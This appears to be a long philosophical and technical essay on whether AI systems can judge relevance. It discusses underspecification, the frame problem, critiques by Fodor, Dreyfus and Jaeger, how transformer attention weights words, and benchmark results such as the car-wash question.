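Image recognition once relied on features that engineers designed by hand. Networks with only a few built-in assumptions overtook that approach, and networks with even weaker assumptions have since largely replaced them, as Ebtekar and colleagues recount. How features are weighted now depends less on a designer's theory of the task and more on the data. Architecture still matters, and in language models it includes attention, a mechanism that computes how much each token draws on the others.

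People can also describe in words how much different features should matter, then train a model to follow that description. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) starts from written specifications of 66 values, such as "non-condescending engagement". A language model wrote 5,000 example conversations from each specification, and the researchers trained other models on them. In medicine, *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) builds clinicians' expectations into a model that predicts risk for prostate cancer patients. Other methods infer what people value from how they behave.

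Descriptions are a limited way to teach a model how much each feature matters. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested the effect of training a language model on documents about the desired behaviour before its final training. The documents can influence how the model generalises from examples that fit more than one lesson, but they work less well when the model gets no direct examples of the behaviour at any stage.

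### Models that score alike and behave differently

Sometimes none of these sources determines which features a model relies on, and the result depends on chance, through the seed, a number that determines the parameters' random starting values. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined the consequences in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data.

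One of their examples is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, case numbers determine only the growth rate, β − 1/*D*. A disease with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so both fit the early data equally well. But in the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

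The researchers then trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The average fell to 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease likewise varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training data.

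Their language experiment bears most directly on weighting. They trained 100 versions of a model to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions agreed about equally well with human ratings, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. But they varied widely in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between those associations and real employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The random seed had affected how much gender counted, and the ordinary test didn't reveal this.

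In an underspecified task, the training data support no candidate feature over the others. This differs from the better-known problem of misleading data, where the data point to the wrong feature. For example, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious spots, because the ink predicted cancer in the training pictures.

*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) similarly reports that equally accurate models of data collected over time, such as those a waterworks might use, can make different forecasts. Models can also give the same answer based on different features, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. For example, two pump models might both report a fault tonight, one because of the vibration and the other because of the time of year.

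Picking the best seed does not reliably solve the problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often it can be proved that small changes to a picture won't change a model's answer. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%, but for pictures of frost on Mars the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

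Language models trained on the same data may differ less as they get larger. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in their seeds. The models became more alike early in training and then diverged, and only the larger ones later converged again. Their predictions were also closer on common words than on rare ones. Agreement on typical text is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found in unusual cases.

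The practical response is to test for the behaviour that matters. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest test that can distinguish two models that fit the same data. For the two pump rules, that test would be one evening with a very high reading after a cleaning. Having many equally accurate models also lets people choose among them, and researchers predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes search for less discriminatory models this way, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). But if one model would refuse someone a loan and an equally accurate one would approve it, the refusal is hard to justify. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes methods for reducing such conflicts.

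### Whether a person must supply the weighting

Premise 2 is true, and the mathematics supports a stronger version of it than its defenders usually claim. Labelling a new case requires a weighting, and part of that weighting must come from outside the bare data. But the theorems don't restrict which outside source supplies that part, or when. The pump model's weight of −3 for a cleaning came from a mechanic's labels and a designer's choice of formula, long before tonight. That satisfies the theorems as well as an operator's decision at the control desk would.

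The theorems apply to the operator too. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born to compute one fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. A creature survives a day only if its answer is right, and the first three days test 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with every possible function in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. Selection can favour good guessers only if the starting population was already biased towards some functions. They argue that real evolution had such a bias because molecules form simple mechanisms more readily than complicated ones. Education, experience and culture then add to what people inherit. The operator's sense of what matters at the pump therefore also depends on what they inherited and learned before this evening.

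The counting step applies to human judgement too, because it doesn't depend on how a guess is made. A defender of premise 5 could object that the theorems concern algorithms and that human judgement isn't one, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald do say that the results don't apply to reasoning with irreducibly informal elements. Still, anyone asked what the function does to 0 has to name one of 19 numbers, and each is right in the same share of the functions that fit. A person can beat those odds only by using something besides the three examples. People usually have plenty else to draw on, but a machine can have other inputs too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms already take two inputs, the data and an explicit set of assumptions for the task.

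The claim that the information must come from a human is partly supported. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an engineer who decides what information an AI system starts with, and who can pass on everything they know but can't create new information. But the theorems don't require the source to be human. They also describe a network that other researchers trained entirely on the output of randomly generated programs, which learned to favour simple patterns without any human labels or text. People set up that experiment, but they didn't tell the network which features matter.

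Sometimes the missing information is what a person wants, and only that person can supply it. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) studies requests for code that leave open a choice between two reasonable conventions, where neither is correct until someone picks one. Asking a model several times is a poor way to find this kind of gap. The paper cites an experiment by Richter and Papadakis in which models given an unclear task settled on one interpretation and kept to it. That interpretation was wrong on 3% of the tasks in one standard set and on 18 to 32% in a harder one. The paper's remedy is to record the person's choice before anything goes wrong. A waterworks manager could likewise decide in advance how many false alarms are as bad as one missed fault, and the pump model could apply that decision every night.

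## Relevance and the problem of considering everything

A waterworks manager can decide beforehand how bad a false alarm is, because everyone knows false alarms matter. Premise 3 concerns facts that nobody could have listed in advance, such as the ladder a mechanic left against the pipe. AI researchers ran into an early form of this problem in the 1960s, when they tried to express in logic what a program needs to know about the effects of its actions.

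### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. In one of their examples, a person looks up someone's number in the telephone book, dials it and starts a conversation. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to prove from a set of formulas that this would work, but the proof failed because the formulas did not rule out that the caller's telephone would disappear, or that the other person would leave home, in the meantime. They had to add the assumption that the caller would still have a telephone, and the other person would still be at home, after the caller looked up the number.

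The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example. A red object is in a house. One rule is that painting an object gives it a new colour, and another is that moving an object gives it a new position. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that it is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour.

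The obvious remedy is to add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. Because most actions leave most properties unchanged, a program with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* of these axioms, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

A single default rule, the "common-sense law of inertia", can replace them. Under this rule, an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express the rule because adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. The rule's conclusions must be open to exceptions, such as moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its color. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions. This took years and produced some embarrassing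 failures, but according to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved.

The solution shows that a program can sometimes work without a list that nobody could finish, but it still depends on a sensible choice of properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this with the "fridgeon", which he defined as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. Switching off the refrigerator then changes an astronomical number of particles, so it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged. As with "grue", someone or something has to exclude the silly properties first.

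### The robot and the bomb

Philosophers took over the name for a wider problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes it as explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant in a context. The best-known illustration is a story in Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984).

A robot called R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room that also contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls out the wagon, which also holds the bomb. R1 has that fact in its memory but has not worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb too.

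The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its planned actions. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their next robot, R2D1, sorts implications by relevance so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list, when the bomb goes off.

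R2D1 fails because marking a fact as irrelevant takes time, just as using it does. A robot with only a few hundred stored facts could check them all in time after every action, but one with as much knowledge as a person could not.

Many programs have used a shortcut that the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the facts that an action directly changes and leaves the rest as they are. For example, when a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it updates the cup's position and the cupboard's contents. This usually works, but it fails if there was a spoon in the cup, because the program doesn't update the spoon's position. The relevant consequences also depend on the task. Being able to fill the cup matters if the robot is making tea, and the newly exposed shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard.

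Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, was sceptical of this wider use of the term and thought the philosophical objections it covers were only superficially related to McCarthy and Hayes's problem. Solving their problem certainly doesn't solve R2D1's.

Dennett credited AI researchers with discovering the wider problem, which he didn't think was limited to AI. Someone making a turkey sandwich and pouring a beer at midnight relies on facts too dull to notice, such as that beer is no longer in the bottle once it is in the glass. They also know countless other facts, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, but don't go through them one by one. Yet if they had heard that the turkey was poisoned, they wouldn't make the sandwich. Any theory of human thought has to explain how the relevant facts affect a person's actions in time.

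### Fodor's case against computation

Fodor argued that two properties of belief make this especially hard to explain. One is that any belief may be relevant to any other. He compared ordinary thinking to science, where a finding in botany could matter in astronomy if someone found the connection. If thousands of viewers flush their toilets at half-time, even the FA Cup final could be relevant to a water pump.

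The other property is that some standards apply to a person's beliefs as a whole. Simplicity is Fodor's main example. When two explanations fit the evidence, people tend to prefer the one that leaves their overall view simpler. But how much a belief complicates matters depends on what else the person believes or intends. The belief that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates the plans of someone who means to sail to Chicago, but not those of someone who means to drive.

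Fodor was discussing a theory that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations in the mind. Each step responds only to the form of the representations it examines, meaning their parts and how the parts fit together. "There will be no wind tomorrow" has the same form in the sailor's mind and the driver's, so a step that examines this sentence alone can't determine how much it complicates either person's plan. A program could examine the sentence together with the entire plan, or in the worst case with every belief the person has. It would then have the necessary information, but each step would take far too long. Fodor concluded that this kind of computation either considers too little to get the right answer or takes too long to be useful. He compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

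The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, so speed alone is not the obstacle. It is unclear how a thinker could work out that those two topics in particular were worth looking up.

Language models weaken Fodor's argument because they don't store beliefs as separate sentences. What a model has learned is spread across its parameters, and in the simplest designs nearly all of them are used to compute every token. Using everything the model has learned therefore takes about the same amount of computation whatever the question is. The attention mechanism also lets the words "no wind" have one effect after a mention of a sailing boat and another after a mention of a car. So the model isn't limited to either examining one sentence or searching through all of them.

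This doesn't guarantee that the model gives the relevant facts the right weight. Its answers to different questions may also be inconsistent, so the standards that apply to beliefs as a whole remain the harder part of Fodor's challenge.

### Whether people solve it

People often miss what matters. A beginner at chess sees the whole board and knows all the rules but fails to foresee the consequences of a move. If human reasoning counts as rational despite such failures, it seems unfair to require a machine to consider everything. The philosopher Sheldon Chow argued in 2013 that people don't solve the general problem either. On this view, premise 5 overstates human ability if it means that people weigh the whole situation, because they too rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work.

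Fodor replied that pointing out that people use heuristics does not explain how a heuristic picks out the facts worth considering, which was the original question. His demand for an explanation is fair, but engineers can build something that works without being able to explain it fully, and evolution needed no explanation at all. If experience or training has set the limits of a heuristic well enough, a system can find the relevant facts most of the time even though nobody can state the rule it follows. The waterworks needs this practical success, and would also need to know how often the heuristic fails.

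### Dreyfus on situations that already have meaning

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Hubert Dreyfus (2007) rejected the assumption that people search for what is relevant. He had earlier criticised a proposal by Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Minsky suggested giving programs "frames", which were descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, with the facts that normally matter in each. Dreyfus replied that a program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. To do that, it would need another frame to pick out the facts that identify birthday parties, then another to choose that frame, and so on without end. In the 1960s and early 1970s, programmers avoided this difficulty by restricting their programs to "micro-worlds", where they had decided beforehand which few features could matter.

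Dreyfus drew his alternative from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this view, people see situations as already meaningful, rather than starting with meaningless facts and then attaching importance to them. Someone leaving a room simply goes out, perhaps without noticing the door, and without identifying an object, classifying it as a door and looking up what doors are for. Experience changes how situations look instead of adding entries to a store of facts. To someone who has lived in a city for years, its streets look different, and the right turning stands out. A seasoned operator who walks into the pump house might likewise notice the ladder without searching for anything.

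Dennett's essay raises a strong objection to this kind of evidence. People are aware of only the surface of what goes on in their heads, so a search could take place without their noticing it. Dennett compares a philosopher who relies on introspection to someone trying to work out a magician's trick by watching closely from the audience. The snack-maker would have behaved differently on learning that the turkey was poisoned, so something in the brain must be sensitive to such information, whether or not the person notices a search.

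Dreyfus did not think machines had to store facts in Minsky's way. He discussed robots by Rodney Brooks that consulted their sensors continually instead of keeping an internal model of the world. He also discussed Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a computer game by responding to what things were for. He thought both were improvements but avoided the frame problem without solving it. Their designers had fixed which features could be relevant, and neither system could learn that something new had become relevant.

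Learned models meet part of this demand. Training changes how a language model responds without adding sentences to a list, which is closer to Dreyfus's picture of experience than to Minsky's. A model that reads about candles, a cake and a child in a paper hat needs no separate frame for recognising a party, so the regress doesn't start. But the model has no body. Dreyfus suggested that people respond to a world organised by their "needs, interests, and bodily capacities", and a language model gets these only through what people have written about their own. Whether that is enough for judging relevance depends on whether doing so requires having needs of one's own.

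### The argument from living things

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that it does. They use "relevance realization" for the ability to pick out what matters, and attribute it to every organism, including bacteria. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture it, and that machines therefore can't think and act as people do. This version of the in-principle claim rests on three main premises.

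**Algorithms work only in small worlds.** The statistician Leonard Savage used the term "small world" for one where every problem is well defined. Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm always operates in a small world, because somebody has fixed its symbols and operations in advance. Organisms live in a large world, where there is no definite set of features that might matter. Before an organism can apply even a rule of thumb, it must pick out the features the rule is about. If another algorithm picked them, it would need its own predefined set, which leads to a regress much like the one Dreyfus described.

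A language model has a fixed set of tokens, but this restricts it less than the premise suggests. A set of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ descriptions that are 1,000 tokens long. Nobody has listed them, and many describe a ladder against a pipe. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that even an astronomically large space is still predefined. But human senses also have a fixed form. The eye sends signals along a limited set of nerve fibres that were in place long before the person saw the ladder.

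The regress also stops if the picking is a habit rather than another deliberate selection. An example from Jaeger and colleagues supports this. They count a bacterium's swimming towards sugar and away from poison as basic relevance realization, but describe it as an evolved automatism, produced by trial and error over countless generations, with little flexibility and no awareness. Trial and error also sets the parameters of a learned model, so the difference between the bacterium and the model must lie elsewhere. Jaeger and colleagues locate it in the goals of each.

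**Relevance depends on having goals of one's own.** Jaeger and colleagues define a feature's relevance in terms of the organism's goals and how the situation helps or hinders them. If nothing is good or bad for a system, nothing can be relevant to it. Algorithms have only the purposes that people give them.

The definition makes relevance depend on what the goal is, and that goal can be one that someone else has set. If the goal is to keep the town supplied with water, the missing spare pump is relevant because the best decision would be different if the spare were available. That is true whether the goal belongs to the operator, the waterworks or nobody in the building. Night operators often work towards goals that their employers set, and can still tell which facts matter.

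Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the spare pump is relevant to the waterworks and not to the model. That may be true, but the waterworks needs to know what is relevant to it. A more practical difficulty is that borrowed goals are usually incomplete. "Keep the water running" does not specify how much money to spend or how much risk a mechanic should take. People fill such gaps partly from their own concerns, and some philosophers hold that judgement requires caring in this way. A model has to fill them from its training or by asking. This supports the source claim, since the missing priorities would still come largely from people.

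**Goals of one's own come from self-maintenance.** A living cell continually makes and repairs its own parts. For example, its enzymes drive the reactions that supply the material for more enzymes. If this process stops, the cell dies, so whatever keeps it going is good for the cell. Jaeger and colleagues believe that true motivation can arise only from this kind of fragility. A program can't die in this way, and it runs only when something outside it starts it.

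This is a plausible account of how goals first appeared on Earth, but it doesn't show that they can't arise in other ways. A bacterium has a goal of its own but can't tell a worn bearing from a loose sensor, so self-maintenance isn't enough for contextual judgement. Showing that it is necessary would require identifying something about the pump that only a mortal system could get right. The operator's life doesn't depend on the label either. Jaeger and colleagues would say that human concerns developed out of the need to survive. That may be true as history without limiting what a machine can learn from those concerns.

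Jaeger and colleagues also use the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's mathematical claim that no algorithm can completely describe a self-producing system, whose parts define and produce one another. They accept that this would refute the conjecture that every physical process is computable, so their conclusion depends on a strong and disputed claim about physics.

They compare the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that there are truths any given consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove. Computers still prove theorems despite this limit. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization, and deny only that it can capture all of it. A model could fall short of complete relevance realization and still notice the ladder as often as the operator does. The argument therefore doesn't show how many mistakes a model will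 make, which is what the present-day claim is about.

### A written test of the frame problem

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 language models on a written version of the problem. Each model had to act as a city guide for someone going to the library. The prompt listed ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that might collapse, free ice cream at a shopping mall and mimosa in bloom. The model had to state which facts affected the route and which it could ignore. The same prompt then added that a path near the café was closed and that the visitor wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards.

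Each model answered five times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers out of 60 for qualities such as relevance, logic and flexibility. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Small models did much worse, and Microsoft's Phi-1 scored zero every time.

The grades are not very reliable. GPT-4o was the only grader, and it marked its own answers along with the others. Oka describes the answers from two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 as identical in content, at least on the surface, but GPT-4o gave one version 28 and the other 19. No people took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

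Even perfect grades would prove little about premise 3, because Oka had already done the part that is supposed to be impossible by selecting ten facts from everything happening in a city. The model only had to sort them, whereas R2D1 struggled with thousands of facts that nobody had selected. A model may also have been trained on many discussions of the frame problem, and it can write sensibly about relevance but still fail to use the right fact when it acts. Some models that handle explicit lists well have missed an unstated requirement, as when they advised people to walk to a car wash. A harder test would leave the important fact unmarked in a long record, or make the model ask for it, and then check what the model did. The wearable-data questions in the earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues come closer to this, since the models had to find the relevant days themselves.

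### Keeping track of a changing situation

In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) studied a problem closer to the original one of 1969. They gave language models puzzles in which a series of actions changes a small world of blocks, trucks or crates, and asked what was true at the end. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024.

Wu and Liu found errors that match three classic problems in AI. Sometimes the model described an action as changing unrelated objects, or as leaving unchanged the object it was supposed to affect, which is a failure to handle the frame problem. Sometimes the model missed an indirect effect. For example, after someone moved a block from on top of another block to the table, the model reported that the moved block's top was clear but missed that the other block's top was now clear too. Sometimes it invented extra conditions for an action that was possible,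 or failed to recognize that the conditions were already met.

Their method, ProRAC, removes many of these errors. A language model first extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question. The program then calls the model once per action to write out the new state of every object. Finally, the model compares the final state with the question. In one domain, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on questions about effects rose from 52.2% to 100%. The method helped the smaller GPT-4o-mini less, and it sometimes made GPT-4o worse. In a domain whose starting description listed every connection between locations, GPT-4o's score for tracking the state fell from 80% to 53.3%. Wu and Liu also found errors in the answer key for one set of puzzles and corrected those they could identify, so small differences in the scores mean little.

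Many of the original mistakes were evidently bookkeeping errors, because the same models avoided them when they handled one action at a time. Wu and Liu argue that a model that can't reliably solve toy puzzles is even less likely to succeed in the real world. That is a reasonable warning about the models they tested, but the two tasks require somewhat different abilities. The puzzles specify every object and rule, and the model has to apply the rules without mistakes. ProRAC succeeds by going through every object after every action, as R1D1 might have done in a nearly empty room. A waterworks has too many objects for that, so a model would have to ignore most of them and still notice the ladder.

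## How language models weight what they read

A language model that reads the waterworks' maintenance log has to disregard nearly all of it but still pick out the ladder against the pipe. Premise 4 implies that it can't, because learned models only repeat weightings that training fixed. That describes the small pump model, but it fits language models less well because they compute the weight of each word anew for every text, even though training fixes their parameters too.

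### How attention works

The attention mechanism computes these weights. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built a translation system around this mechanism and named the design the transformer. The leading language models still use versions of that design.

A transformer represents each token as a vector. It multiplies that vector by three matrices (grids of parameters) to get three more vectors, called the query, key and value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information to look for in the rest of the text, the key represents the kind of information the token contains, and the value is the information it passes on. Training sets the matrices, but the queries, keys and values also depend on the text.

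One formula covers the whole step:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. To update one token, the model multiplies its query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products for that key. The total tends to be large when the query and key point in similar directions. The model divides each total by √*d* to give every token a score. Softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Finally, the model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

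Suppose a log entry mentions the bearing, the intake and the sensor, and ends with the words "rising reading". The model is updating "reading", and for simplicity only the three pump parts receive weight. Keys in the original transformer had 64 entries, so √*d* is 8. If the totals for the three parts are 16, 8 and 0, dividing by 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. *e*² is about 7.39, *e*¹ is about 2.72 and *e*⁰ is 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

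Without the division by 8, "bearing" would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that such extreme weights slow training, since small changes to the parameters then barely affect the result.

If the entry ended with "flickering reading" instead, a well-trained model might reverse the scores, because a flickering value suggests a loose sensor more than a worn bearing.

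| Earlier word | Score with "rising" | Weight | Score with "flickering" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bearing | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.09 |
| intake | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| sensor | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.67 |

The parameters are the same in both cases. The reversal is possible because a transformer repeats attention over several layers. In the first layer, the query for "reading" is the same in both entries because it depends only on that word and its position. But this layer mixes some of "rising" or "flickering" into the vector for "reading", so the second layer computes a different query, and the scores of all the earlier words can change.

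Each layer also contains several "heads", each of which uses its own matrices to compute its own set of weights. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 heads in each of 96 layers, so it computed 9,216 sets of weights for every token.

A defender of premise 4 could correctly point out that the rule for computing the weights is fixed and includes whatever inductive bias the model has. But a fixed rule can produce different weights in different contexts. The pump model is inflexible because its formula doesn't let one fact change how much another counts. A transformer can give a ladder almost no weight on a thousand evenings and a great deal on the next, if something else in the log makes the ladder important.

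The night operator would normally remember misjudging a log. Because the model's parameters are fixed, if it misjudges tonight's log, it will misjudge the same text in the same way next week, unless someone adds the outcome to the text or retrains the model.

### Context and the meaning of words

Jumbly Grindrod, a philosopher at the University of Reading, has examined what theory of meaning this mechanism amounts to. Philosophers disagree about how far context determines what a sentence means. One of their examples is "The leaves are green", said of a plant whose brown leaves someone has painted green. The sentence is true on some occasions and false on others, depending on the speakers' interests. Contextualists think every sentence can vary in this way. Semantic minimalists think each sentence has a constant literal meaning, even if speakers often use it to communicate something else.

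Grindrod (2026) argues in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that transformers combine elements of both views. Each word starts with a standing vector that is the same in every text. In BERT, an early transformer, the words closest to "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk", so its standing vector lies between geology and music. Attention then shifts the vector towards one sense or the other. In practice, no word's vector passes through the layers unchanged, which is close to what contextualists believe about language.

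Training, not the model's design, determines which words are sensitive to context and which features of the context can affect them. This matters for premise 3 because a model can therefore respond to a feature of the situation that no designer listed.

Grindrod assumes that language models interpret sentences, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues would dispute. But Grindrod's argument doesn't depend entirely on that assumption. Even if a transformer understands nothing, it could serve as a scientific model of interpretation by showing one way that context and standing meaning could interact.

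For the pump, a bigger limitation is that judging a fact's importance is harder than finding the right sense of a word. A model may correctly interpret "ladder" as something to climb, rather than a tear in a pair of tights, and still ignore the ladder in its diagnosis.

### What an attention weight measures

It is tempting to read the weights as a record of what mattered to the model. In the example above, "bearing" had a weight of 0.67, so it seems to have mattered most. But the model adds up weighted values, and a large weight on a tiny value contributes very little. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure a token's contribution to the output of an attention step as

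contribution = weight × (length of value ÷ length of output) × cos(angle between value and output)

Suppose the value vectors for "bearing", "intake" and "sensor" all point the same way and have lengths of 0.1, 3 and 1. Multiplying by the attention weights gives 0.067, 0.72 and 0.09, so "intake" supplies 82% of the output, although its attention weight was only 0.24. A contribution can also be negative, if a value vector points against the output.

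Something like this happens constantly in real models. The first token of a text often gets a large share of the attention and contributes little to the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four ways of ranking tokens by importance, using four models of about seven or eight billion parameters. They removed the values of the highest-ranked tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. A good ranking should identify the tokens whose removal does the most damage. Ranking by attention weight alone was the worst of the four methods, and ranking by contribution was the best. (They left tokens such as the first one in place, because removing those causes damage unrelated to meaning.)

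Even a contribution describes only one attention step, and an answer depends on many layers of attention with other processing in between. Changing a fact and checking whether the decision changes is a more direct way to find out whether the fact affected it.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question about washing a car spread across social media. The car wash is 50 metres away, and the user asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance favours walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

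The distance is salient, meaning it draws attention whether or not it is relevant. The need for the car is a hidden constraint, a condition that the plan has to meet but the question doesn't mention. This constraint should determine the answer at any distance.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model through Opper, a service that gives access to many models. Eleven chose driving when asked once. When asked ten times, only five chose it every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the same two answers without further context, 71.5% chose driving. Only seven models did better. The human result is also a problem for a strong version of premise 5, though survey respondents have less reason to think about the question than someone who needs to wash their car.

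Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the first attempt, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later attempts it gave the same argument but recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response mentioned that the car might have to go through the car wash, but still recommended walking. Whether a model answers correctly is therefore weak evidence of whether it identified the decisive fact.

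Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined the weighing itself in seven models with downloadable parameters. They varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and computed

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each answer. The model prefers walking when *s* is above zero. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. If the hidden constraint settled the matter, *s* for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance, while *s* for the coffee shop would fall as the distance grew.

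Instead, the two curves had nearly the same shape in every model, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. The constraint lowered the car-wash curve by a roughly constant amount. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, *s* at 10 metres was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, so the need for the car cut the odds in favour of walking from about 4,400 to 1 to about 130 to 1. The model began to favour driving to the car wash only at 2 kilometres.

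The small pump model also treats a cleaning as a fixed deduction that a strong enough vibration outweighs. Adding and subtracting works when each fact is a piece of evidence, but it fails when one fact should override the others. Attention lets a model handle such cases, since one word can change how much another counts, but these models had evidently not learned to do so here.

Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, but its curve had the same shape as the others'. It had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest deduction was enough to produce the right answer. In Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and asked for a reason, the same model answered correctly once in ten attempts.

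Li and colleagues computed these scores without letting the models write anything first, so the sweeps show a model's immediate preference. A model that works through the problem in writing may reach a different answer.

An early version of Li and colleagues' paper emphasised that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal in the six failing models. They obtained this ratio by replacing each phrase with one of opposite meaning, such as "100km away from my home" for the distance and "buy a coffee" for the goal. When they used vaguer phrases instead, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 19. They now treat the comparison as qualitative, which is sensible because changing 100 metres to 100 kilometres is hardly equivalent to changing the errand.

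### Questions in pairs

A model could also answer the car-wash question correctly by always recommending driving. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which the hidden constraint applies in one version and a small edit removes it in the other. For example, someone who wants to wash a car has to drive to the car wash, but someone who wants to buy a gift card there can walk. In another pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the difficulty of carrying the object.

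Let *p*A be the probability that a model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and *p*R the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint has been removed. The measure of how well the model distinguishes the two cases is

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action essentially every time the constraint applied, so its *p*A was 1.00. It also chose that action in 18% of cases where the constraint was absent, so *S* = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. A model that always recommended driving would have the same *p*A, but its *S* would be 1 − 1 = 0.

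Li and colleagues ran ten models on every question seven times. They compared the results with the answers of trained human raters, five of whom judged each version.

| | *p*A (constraint applies) | *p*R (constraint removed) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
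| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
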